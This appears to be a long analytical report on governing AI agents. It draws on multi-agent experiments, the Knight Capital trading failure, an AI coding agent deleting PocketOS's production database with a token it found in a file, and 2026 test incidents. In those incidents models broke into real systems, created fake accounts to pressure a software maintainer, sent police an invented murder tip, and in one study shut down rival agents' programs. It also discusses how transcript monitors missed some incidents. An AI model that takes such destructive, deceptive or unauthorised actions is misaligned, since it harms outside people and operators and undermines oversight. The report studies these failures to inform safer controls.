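A lead mattered less where people had already set the priorities. In another setting, four agents competed to get their users' software fixes into a release before a deadline. Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's order of priority did about as well without a lead as with one.

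A lead hardly helped with group orders of food or lodging. One user in each group had a particular request, such as only a side dish, and the coordinator honored it about twice as often as separate agents did. The request had nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before reading the message. The researchers reran failed orders with different changes. With Opus 5, letting only a lead place the order fixed 47% of them, about the same as trying again without changes. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73%.

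In a simulated clinic, agents for urgent patients had to find appointments in a full calendar. The team often failed to book a visit even when one agent had all the facts about a patient. Stricter instructions, including a rule against offering urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, raised Opus 5's success rate from about 71% to 95%. The coordinator reached 84% without them.

These agents had no common principal, so a lead could improve the total only by overruling some users. Each researcher could have stopped their own agent, but nobody in the scenario had authority over all of them. An employer could appoint someone to set priorities for its researchers' budget. Strangers whose agents book from the same calendar may have no such person. Paliskara and colleagues warn that a lead is not always available in groups that form on their own.

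The settings were artificial. The researchers used models rather than people to judge whether an agent had consented to losing its job, and did not check those judgments against human ones. The main scores, however, came directly from the logs.

### Searching for bugs and fighting over a codebase

Anthropic's earlier study *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) suggests why a lead works in some settings and not in others. It reports that agents cooperate well when they can treat each other as tools, making a clear request and getting a clear answer. They have trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear rank.

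Searching for security flaws suits the first kind of cooperation, because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil anyone else's work. According to 冷眸's (2026) account of the study, *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum search 15 open-source projects. They found 266 flaws while writing about 27 million tokens, whereas agents working separately found 21 flaws while writing about 6.5 million.

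The coordinated agents used roughly 100,000 tokens per flaw overall, compared with 310,000 for the separate agents, but about the same number within the core folders to which Anthropic had confined the separate agents. The coordinated agents had searched more code, and about half of their finds were outside those folders. The two groups found only 12 flaws in common, so the coordinated agents had looked in different places, which they had chosen themselves.

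The agents did less well on tasks that depended on each other. They sometimes avoided conflict by cutting their work off from the others', and adding agents did not automatically speed up the work. *Anthropic曝光多Agent隐患！放一起乱成一锅粥了* (一水, 2026), a second account, says that appointing one agent as chief executive did not end the disorder.

Anthropic also split information among agents so that they could find the right answer only by pooling it. The best groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, less often than one agent that had all the facts. Making agents more sceptical of each other led them to dismiss others that were right, while making them more open made them easier to manipulate.

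The worst conflict came when Anthropic told three agents to convert the same code, each into a different language. Depending on the model, an agent prepared to take away its rivals' permissions or repeatedly shut down their programs. A lead could not have satisfied all three instructions, so the person who gave them had to withdraw two.

### Span of control and the zone of indifference

Human organisations have long dealt with many of these problems. In February, before these experiments, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew on that experience in their framework for delegating to agents. The experiments offer a way to test several of their proposals.

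The time it takes to judge results limits a manager's span of control. If each agent delivers a result every *T* minutes and the manager needs *t* minutes to judge it, the manager can keep up with at most *T*/*t* agents. If each agent delivers hourly and each result takes two minutes to judge, the limit is 30 agents. With 999 helpers each delivering a result every hour, Anthropic's lead would have had 3.6 seconds to judge each one.

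It could manage so many because Lean and the grader did most of the checking, and helpers could claim tasks from the database. The leads in the budget experiment, by contrast, had to weigh competing jobs, and at 16 users they had already lost their advantage over the coordinator. The contrast between 999 and 16 supports the observation by Tomašev and colleagues that span of control depends on the task. The same formula applies to a person, who will usually need a larger *t*.

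In organisation theory, the zone of indifference is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without question. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to question, and then to challenge it or ask a person.

Srinivasan's programmers had a wide zone of indifference. They kept to their modules even when they saw harm that a single agent would have tried to fix. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that this is often what a user wants, since an agent that goes beyond its task can do damage too. They tried to narrow the zone by making every programmer responsible, but this did not work reliably. They changed only the instructions, however, and models trained to question requests might do better. So far, giving one agent the duty to question everything has worked better.

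Tomašev and colleagues recommend "contract-first decomposition", in which a delegator keeps dividing a task until each piece is small enough to verify, for instance with a formal proof or an automated test. The Fermat run, with its 60 statements that agents could divide further, comes close to this. It worked because correct proofs of the parts combine into a correct proof of the whole.

Eight software modules can each pass their own tests while the finished program sends sepsis patients home. In the sepsis experiment, reviewing the modules separately did not fix this problem, so the contract must also include a test of the assembled system and name who must run it.

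The framework's answer to long chains has a similar problem. If agent A can't watch agent C directly, the agent between them, B, checks C's work and sends A a signed report. Every report could be true without A learning that the modules fail together.

Tomašev and colleagues also worry that diffusion of responsibility can hide who is to blame. They would counter it with strict roles and firm limits on what each agent may do. The sepsis team had fairly strict roles, and part of the problem was that its members kept to them. The safety lead helped because it could cross the boundaries between modules. A team can combine both approaches by giving most agents narrow roles and one agent authority over the whole, but that agent then needs the closest supervision. At the furniture maker, an agent that could correct every other agent's work could also change any supplier's account number.

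### Why a proof is easier to hand over than a purchasing department

The Fermat run shows that a very large team can finish a long task without a person directing it, provided people have set the goal, the limits and the test of success. It also shows that one agent can lead 999 others, at least when a computer checks the work. It is much weaker evidence about jobs without such a test, and Martin calls it a "toy experiment".

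A formal proof is finished when Lean accepts it, and Lean rejects a wrong step however cleverly it is explained. People could therefore ignore how the agents had arrived at the proof. They still had to get the statement right, because Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement as written, which might not be what its author meant. People's judgment mattered most before the run, when Anthropic fixed the theorem and the definitions.

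Mistakes also did little harm, because a failed proof wastes only time and computing power, and the agents could not reach a bank, a customer or the internet. The run is weak evidence of how the same 1,000 agents would behave with access to all three.

Teams seem to help most on tasks with a clear measure of success. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, found that a team of agents sharing notes solved as many puzzles as four times as many agents working alone. But they found that separate agents may do better when computing power is limited or progress is hard to measure. In October, Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared teams with single agents at building software, using two models at two levels of effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and only one of the four differences in score was statistically significant.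 Whoever decides on deployment should therefore ask whether the job needs a team.

People can set terms in advance for open-ended work too, but the terms will be less exact. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a "delegation envelope", a set of actions that people approve as a rule instead of one by one. An agent may act freely inside the envelope, must ask at its edge, and must refuse or refer the matter to someone else outside it. Because rules in ordinary language leave room for doubt, the agent may take an action *a* only if

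Pr(*a* is within the rules) ≥ α(*R*(*a*))

where *R*(*a*) is how serious the action is, and the required confidence α never falls as *R*(*a*) rises. An agent might need to be 80% sure before it reorders screws and 99.9% sure before it changes a supplier's bank details.

Somebody or something has to estimate that probability, and for a proof Lean makes the estimate unnecessary.

The furniture maker could still make parts of its purchasing nearly as closed as a proof. A program can check that an invoice matches an order and a delivery note, so agents could handle thousands of these with little supervision. Choosing a new timber supplier is harder to check because price, quality and a long relationship with the current supplier can favor different choices. If the owner hasn't decided how much quality or loyalty to give up for a lower price, the agents will decide for her, perhaps without any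 of them treating it as a decision.

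## Two companies whose software acted before anyone stopped it

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a trading program sent unwanted orders for 45 minutes. PocketOS, a small software company, lost its customers' bookings in April 2026 when an AI coding agent deleted a database in nine seconds. In both cases, the software did something nobody at the company had decided it should do. Knight's program followed fixed rules without AI, so part of the problem predates AI agents.

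### How Knight Capital lost control of its order router

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. One of its main trading systems, a router called SMARS, received "parent" orders from Knight's other systems and split them into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

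The fault started with a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on the router's servers. A counter had stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once a parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when a parent order was complete.

In July 2012, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. Knight meant the code to replace an older function called Power Peg, and reused the flag (a software setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. Staff installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. On that server, the flag still switched on Power Peg.

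Knight had a chance to notice the problem before the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they came in.

Seven servers then handled their orders correctly. The eighth received 212 small customer orders and kept sending child orders for each one long after the exchanges had filled it. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were filled, but that information never reached the router. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

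Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account that held them, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. If the positions grew at an even pace, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have taken effect within the first second. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where these had come from.

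Knight's technicians looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then started running Power Peg too.

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. Disconnecting the router would have limited the loss, even if no one understood the fault. But it would also have held up customers' genuine orders, and someone has to have the authority to accept that delay. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide employees in such an emergency and had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

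Knight knew how to build an automatic stop. One of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they exceeded a limit on profits and losses. The company also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to quote prices and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that desk's system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send bad orders.

### The market access rule as a rule about command

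Knight had broken the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010 for brokers with direct access to the exchanges. The rule requires a broker to have controls that stop erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these safeguards and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

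Exclusive control matters most when customers direct their own trading under a broker's identification. If a customer could raise its own limit, the limit would fail when it was needed. The rule therefore gives the broker the scope power and part of the shutdown power, and bars it from handing them to the people whose orders it has to restrain. The finance director in the furniture example followed the same principle when she put the agent's approved suppliers on a list the agent couldn't edit.

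Knight's controls couldn't stop the orders, even though Knight held them exclusively and the SEC didn't accuse it of giving control to anyone else. A firm can meet the rule's requirement for exclusive control and still be unable to use that control in time, so the requirement for automatic limits matters at least as much.

The yearly certification also did little. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a statement that the company had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error he hadn't noticed. Eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar error, all believing that Knight was in compliance. Approval from senior people can apparently be as uninformative as approval from a tired programmer who clicks "allow".

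Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review, among other things, how it installed new code, how it responded to incidents, and whether its capital limits automatically blocked orders.

### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor and stored its data with the cloud provider Railway. The agent deleted the company's production data on Friday 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion on X a day later, as a customer still dealing with the emergency (*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*).

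The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a unit of storage. In an unrelated file, it found a Railway token that Crane had created to add and remove web addresses for the company's services. The agent used the token to send one command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database that customers were using, without asking for confirmation.

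The backups that PocketOS could see were deleted along with the database, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The latest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and emails.

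Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the instructions it had violated. Crane called this a confession, but it's poor evidence of what led to the deletion, because a language model writes such an explanation afterwards and may just produce a plausible one. The reply is still useful because in it the agent quoted a rule against destructive actions. That rule concerned commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, and read literally, it didn't cover cloud storage.

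A few days later, Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The API had treated the agent's request like one from any other program with a valid token. Customers had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through Railway's website, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. A Railway employee had apparently explained this difference in the help-forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) to another customer, who lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did.

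The data was recoverable because Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. On 27 April, Crane reported that Railway's chief executive had told him the company had recovered it. In *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), Tom's Hardware described the recovery as apparently complete and noted that it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API and now also delays deleting the backups.

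The delay protects against the deletion of a volume, but an agent can destroy data in other ways. Another customer accidentally erased a database's contents with a database command. A reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* called this and the PocketOS case "very different scenarios", because PocketOS had lost a whole volume.

### What the token allowed

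Crane and Railway disagree about whether he could have limited the token. He wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", able to do anything, and that customers had wanted narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to a workspace, a project or a single environment within a project, and that apps acting for a user could get finer permissions through OAuth. The token in this case covered Crane's whole account. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's setup process didn't make it obvious which kind to choose.

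The narrower tokens might not have saved the database, because they limited only the environment Crane's token would work in, and he needed to limit the actions it could take. If the web addresses belonged to the production service, he would have needed a production token, and by Abdelwahab's description, an ordinary project token that could change addresses could also delete volumes. A staging token would have prevented the loss but might have been useless for the job he had in mind.

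Crane gave the agent work in staging and created a token for managing web addresses. Neither decision authorized the agent to delete production data. The agent could do more than Crane had authorized because the token allowed more than its purpose required and the agent could read the file that contained it. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had.

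Knight decided to let its router trade, and in 2003 it decided to stop using the router's Power Peg function. Nobody decided to restart Power Peg in 2012, but its code was still on the servers and the reused flag could activate it.

A company can look for this kind of authority before anything goes wrong. It can search for tokens in the files an agent can read, test what each token allows, and ask who decided on each permission. Any permission that nobody remembers deciding to grant is a candidate for removal. Scope attenuation wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because nobody had delegated the token to the agent.

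### The four powers at Knight and PocketOS

| Power | Knight Capital | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Knight chose to install the new code, but nobody chose to run Power Peg | The company chose the agent and gave it a task in staging |
| Scope | Knight set a $2 million limit that blocked nothing | The company relied on written rules, while the token covered the whole account |
| Delegation | The router split parent orders into child orders with no working count to end the process | Crane mentions no subagents, but the agent took up authority he had created for another purpose |
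| Shutdown | Staff could disconnect the router, but no procedure told them when | Nobody had time to stop the agent, and only Railway could recover the data |

Knight's people gradually lost the benefit of being able to shut the software down, because they spent 45 minutes on a diagnosis that they could have done after disconnecting. At PocketOS, that ability was useless from the start, because even someone watching with a finger on the right key would probably not have understood the command before Railway carried it out. Crane needed a way to undo the deletion, and Railway controlled that. He asked for help by tagging Railway's chief executive in a public post, and more than 30 hours later he didn't know whether the data still existed.

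A rule like the market access rule would have required PocketOS to put its own check between the agent and Railway. That would be a lot to ask of a small company, but it could have kept a recent copy of the database with another provider, beyond the reach of any Railway token.

### Whether approving each action would have prevented the losses

Requiring human approval of the 212 parent orders would not have helped Knight, because they were genuine customer orders. Requiring it for the child orders would have made the router useless, since a person who spent one second on each of the 4 million resulting trades would need 46 days of nonstop work. A reviewer of the repairs might even have made things worse by approving the removal of the newly installed code, which is a sensible first response to a fault that appears just after installation.

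One approval could have worked, if it had been required days earlier. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server and averted the event. Checking the eight servers takes minutes, but the technician couldn't have supplied that check alone, because someone with authority over installations had to require it.

Approval would have had a better chance of working at PocketOS, because one command did all the damage. A prompt before that command might have saved the database if Crane or a colleague had read it. The command contained the word "volumeDelete", which should look odd to someone who hadn't asked for a deletion. But it identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, and didn't indicate that the volume held live customer data. There is also little reason to rely on a careful reading, because Anthropic's testers approved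 most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or answering a text message. This would be better than an ordinary prompt because the request could name the database and would reach a person outside the agent's program. Railway's 48-hour delay is probably better still for this kind of mistake, because it works even if nobody is paying attention when the agent acts. Someone only has to notice within two days that the database is gone, which took minutes at PocketOS.

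### What carries over from managing people

Companies have long given work to people who might misuse their authority or make mistakes. Diomidis Spinellis's *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (July 2026) compares that history with the use of AI agents. Spinellis thinks that much of the resistance to delegating work to agents is a moral panic, and that the usual questions still apply: what the task is, what controls there are, and who remains accountable. In Spinellis's view, managers remain accountable for the work they delegate.

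Barings, a 230-year-old British bank, collapsed in 1995. Its trader Nick Leeson effectively controlled both the trading and the office that processed and recorded the trades, so he could hide his losses. The inquiry blamed managers for failing to understand the work, separate those duties and act on warnings. Similar versions of all three failures occurred in the later cases. Knight's staff ignored 97 emails and didn't understand what was still on their own servers. At PocketOS, one token could delete both the data and its backups, although nobody there was trying to hide anything.

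Spinellis also describes how Boeing outsourced so much of its 787 airliner that it struggled to see and fix problems. The program ran nearly three years late. He concludes that a company should keep enough expertise to judge a supplier's work and replace the supplier if necessary. PocketOS had left storage, backups and recovery to Railway, and Crane learned how they fitted together only after the deletion.

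Spinellis thinks people who manage agents should still specify the result, grant only the authority the task needs, monitor progress and verify the output, as they would with employees. He thinks the safeguards that employees provide without being asked carry over less well. An employee gradually learns how the organisation works and develops judgment. A conscientious employee may also hesitate at a strange instruction or report a concern, which he thinks an agent is often unlikely to do. Managers have had much less practice at recognising fluent reasoning built on a false premise than at recognising evasion or inexperience in people. An agent can also repeat a small misunderstanding thousands of times before a person would have finished the task once.

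Abdelwahab writes that a person who realises they have made a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. Knight's technicians are a counterexample, since they knew something was badly wrong and still spread the fault to seven more servers. Agents don't always keep going, either. Anthropic found that Claude asks for clarification more often when a task is complex. The difference is one of degree, and a company shouldn't rely on either people or agents to stop in time to protect its database.

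Spinellis would give agents work that is bounded, observable, reversible and objectively checkable, with spending limits, restricted access and records of what they did. He would not leave irreversible financial transactions to them. He argues from management history and offers no measurements of agents, but the two failures fit his argument well. The agent's task in staging seemed to meet his conditions, and would have met them if the agent had been unable to reach production. Knight's trades were irreversible, but no broker could have a person approve each one, so such firms need limits that apply before an order is sent.

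### Who answers for what an agent does

The SEC penalised Knight for its lack of controls, and nobody held the router responsible. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, wants to treat AI agents the same way. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, an interviewer asked him about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website. Ferguson said he would continue to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", according to the transcript in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026). He rejected the idea that agents "have wills and desires of their own" and gave the example of a hammer, saying that "the man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct."

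Ferguson also said that when AI companies announced that an agent had broken loose, the audit trails often showed that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". That may fit some of the AI companies' own test incidents, but it doesn't fit PocketOS, where by Crane's account nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

His broader point still holds there, because the agent didn't supply its own access. But several companies were involved. PocketOS assigned the task and left the token in a file, Cursor built the program that ran the agent, Anthropic trained the model, and Railway designed an API that deleted volumes without delay. The principle that responsibility stays with people leaves open how to divide it among them. Brinsa suggests looking separately at what the developer built, what access the deployer granted and what the user asked for, and warns that a single company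 can fill more than one of these roles.

Ferguson has been cautious about blaming the maker of a tool. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake reviews. Brinsa explains that Ferguson thought the provider of a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use it to break the law. The FTC set aside the order against Rytr in December 2025. Brinsa concludes that Ferguson cares about direction, knowledge, control and conduct, a narrower standard than holding AI developers liable for everything their models do.

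Ferguson's remarks are not law, and he said that it was too early for new statutes and that the FTC should first use the powers it has. Five days later, an FTC spokesperson confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). Other laws may be harder to apply. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that the law professor Paul Ohm warned a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws don't extend easily to agents. The main federal one applies only if a person intentionally accessed a computer, and a company may not have intended what its agent did.

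Zweifel-Keegan expects Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails to mean that companies will need records of who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and what limits they enforced. Crane could publish the exact command that deleted his database and explain where the token came from, but he had no record of anyone deciding that a token for web addresses should be able to delete a database.

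## AI companies' tests that acted on the live internet

Crane knew within minutes that an agent had deleted his company's database. OpenAI and Anthropic took much longer to discover that their models had attacked real organisations during tests in 2026. OpenAI took at least a week, and Anthropic took at least six months to find its earliest incident.

Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a prepared computer and retrieve hidden data. To measure the model's full ability, companies switch off the safeguards that stop their products from hacking. This is reasonable as long as every computer the model can reach belongs to the exercise.

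The dates below come mainly from reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Hugging Face is a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems during a test |
| April | The earliest of three similar incidents with other Claude models |
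| Early to mid-July | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face |
| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were behind the Hugging Face break-in |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic starts a review, stops its cybersecurity tests and finds three incidents |
| 28 July | AISI notices an incident in its own tests |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports its three incidents |
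| August | Anthropic finds test runs that its review missed, which lead it to the January incident |
| 31 August | Anthropic describes its pauses and its conditions for restarting |
| 9 September | Anthropic reports the January incident and revises its explanation |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds the false tip |
| 9 October | Anthropic discloses the tip and other unintended actions |
| 23 October | Anthropic and AISI publish separate studies of the AISI incident |

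The tests differed in who set them up and in whether anyone meant the model to be online.

| Test | Set up by | Intended access | Actual access | Who found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hacking test | OpenAI | Software packages from an internal server | The internet, after the models broke out | Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI later traced it to its own models |
| Anthropic's four hacking tests | Irregular, a contractor | None | The internet | Anthropic, between July and September |
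| AISI's hacking test | AISI | The internet | The internet | AISI, on 28 July |
| Anthropic's web-task test | Anthropic | Live websites | Live websites | Anthropic, on 28 September |

### Internet access that nobody intended

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Within two days of starting, Anthropic found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Three Claude models had reached the internet from environments that Irregular had built and gained access to the real systems of three organisations. One model got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another published a malicious program that ran on 15 real systems.

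Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew this was false, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between them.

This was a failure to control scope. Anthropic decided to run the models and meant to confine them to fictional networks, but didn't make sure they were confined. Its prompts also described the environment without setting any limits. Telling a model "you have no internet access" doesn't forbid it to use the internet, so when the description turned out to be wrong, no instruction prohibited it from doing so. As with the token at PocketOS, the agents had more access than anyone had decided to give them.

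Anthropic chose the models and wrote the prompts, while its contractor, Irregular, built the environment. This division of work made the mistake easier to miss. Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have caught the problem by checking the connections beforehand or reviewing the logs more thoroughly. It had been strengthening its security since early April and had reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Anthropic generally had only a sample of transcripts checked, and only after the tests had finished.

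The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, long enough for someone to step in, whereas PocketOS's agent needed nine seconds. People had the power to shut the models down, but nobody knew there was a reason to use it.

OpenAI had restricted its own test more tightly. According to OpenAI (2026), the models had no direct internet access, but they reached it through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to find the test answers. They also used exposed credentials for four accounts on other services.

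Hugging Face disclosed the break-in the week before OpenAI's announcement, without knowing whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Decoder reported that by then the agents had taken about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, and that OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until at least a week after the first problematic behaviour. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally, but by its own account Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion before the two companies' teams made contact.

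### Internet access given on purpose

AISI had deliberately connected its test to the internet, as it normally did at the time. On 28 July, its security team saw data leaving a test system. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI reviewed 122 runs and found that in 10 of them, agents had taken unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed that nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5.

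In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted. AISI had acknowledged in August that its own design choices partly enabled the behaviour.

The false murder tip also came from a test in which the model was meant to have internet access. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. One page asked for information about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted an invented sighting of a suspect. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide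 Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, give personal details, open or use accounts, or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

In both tests, the models had the access someone had decided to give them, but the conditions set for their deployment were inadequate. Whoever connects an agent to the live internet also has to decide what it may do to people outside the test, who will watch it, and what will end the run. Proper network isolation would have prevented Anthropic's four hacking incidents, but it couldn't have made these two tests safer without turning them into different tests, because they were designed to run on the live internet.

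The terms of the web test covered several obvious dangers and left the rest to the model's judgment. A person trying out websites for an employer would know not to answer an appeal for information about a murder with an invented story, even if the instructions didn't mention it. Banning the model from submitting any forms would have prevented the tip, but it would also have ruled out many ordinary tasks the model might have chosen. Anthropic could have used copies of websites or had a person approve each submission.

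For AISI's test, Anthropic supplied a model without its usual safeguards, and AISI decided how to run it. Anthropic therefore relied on AISI's terms to protect outsiders from the model, much as it had relied on Irregular to keep its other tests offline.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further cases that Anthropic found in its own tests and internal use. For instance, Claude ran commands on an outside server and reached data that its owners had restricted. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. It considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and says they had minimal real-world impact.

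### What the reviews found and missed

The false tip stayed in Anthropic's test logs for 72 days. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the company nor the police knew about it until Anthropic found it on 28 September. The police email about the tip had gone to spam, and nobody had passed the tip on to investigators. The department still called the delay "unacceptable".

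Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs and found unauthorised access in six, or about one in 23,500. The incidents might have stayed hidden without the review, since two of the three affected organisations told Anthropic they hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

For the review, an AI agent searched runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. It missed a set of runs that also had access. Anthropic came across those runs in August while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation, and through them found the January incident, which also occurred in an environment built by Irregular. A wrong belief about access had caused the incidents, so a search based on such beliefs could miss other incidents.

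Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records from training, subagents and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Anthropic said in its September report that the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

This makes it less likely that Anthropic missed another serious break-in, but Claude may have misjudged some of the transcripts. Anthropic tested new monitors on the three incidents from its July report. One type, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Claude Code's auto mode classifier, which doesn't see the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three. Anthropic's new live monitors caught such behaviour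 reliably.

The companies' normal product safeguards would probably have caught most of this if they had been on. Anthropic found that the hacking classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own safeguards in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Both companies had supervised models in dangerous tests less closely than models used by customers.

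### Whether the tests or the models were at fault

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a harness being the software that runs a model during a test. It argued that the models had followed the exercise's instructions and had believed, with some reason, that the real systems were part of it. It was also encouraged that its newest model stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

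On 31 August, Anthropic gave both explanations, a failure of operational security and two faults in the models. The faults were motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On 9 September, Anthropic put more weight on the models' conduct and admitted that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

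It had changed its mind largely because of experiments with the transcripts. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 at different points in the run and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed the outputs one at a time to other copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier conversation. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real.

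The newest model's decision to stop also looked less encouraging when researchers restarted it, because it usually continued the attack. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It became much less likely to proceed when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A clear statement of scope might therefore have stopped Opus 4.7, but there is less reason to think it would have stopped Mythos 5.

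AISI's researchers independently reached similar conclusions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the British test as a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5. The AISI incident is also evidence against blaming everything on an accidental connection, because AISI had connected the model on purpose.

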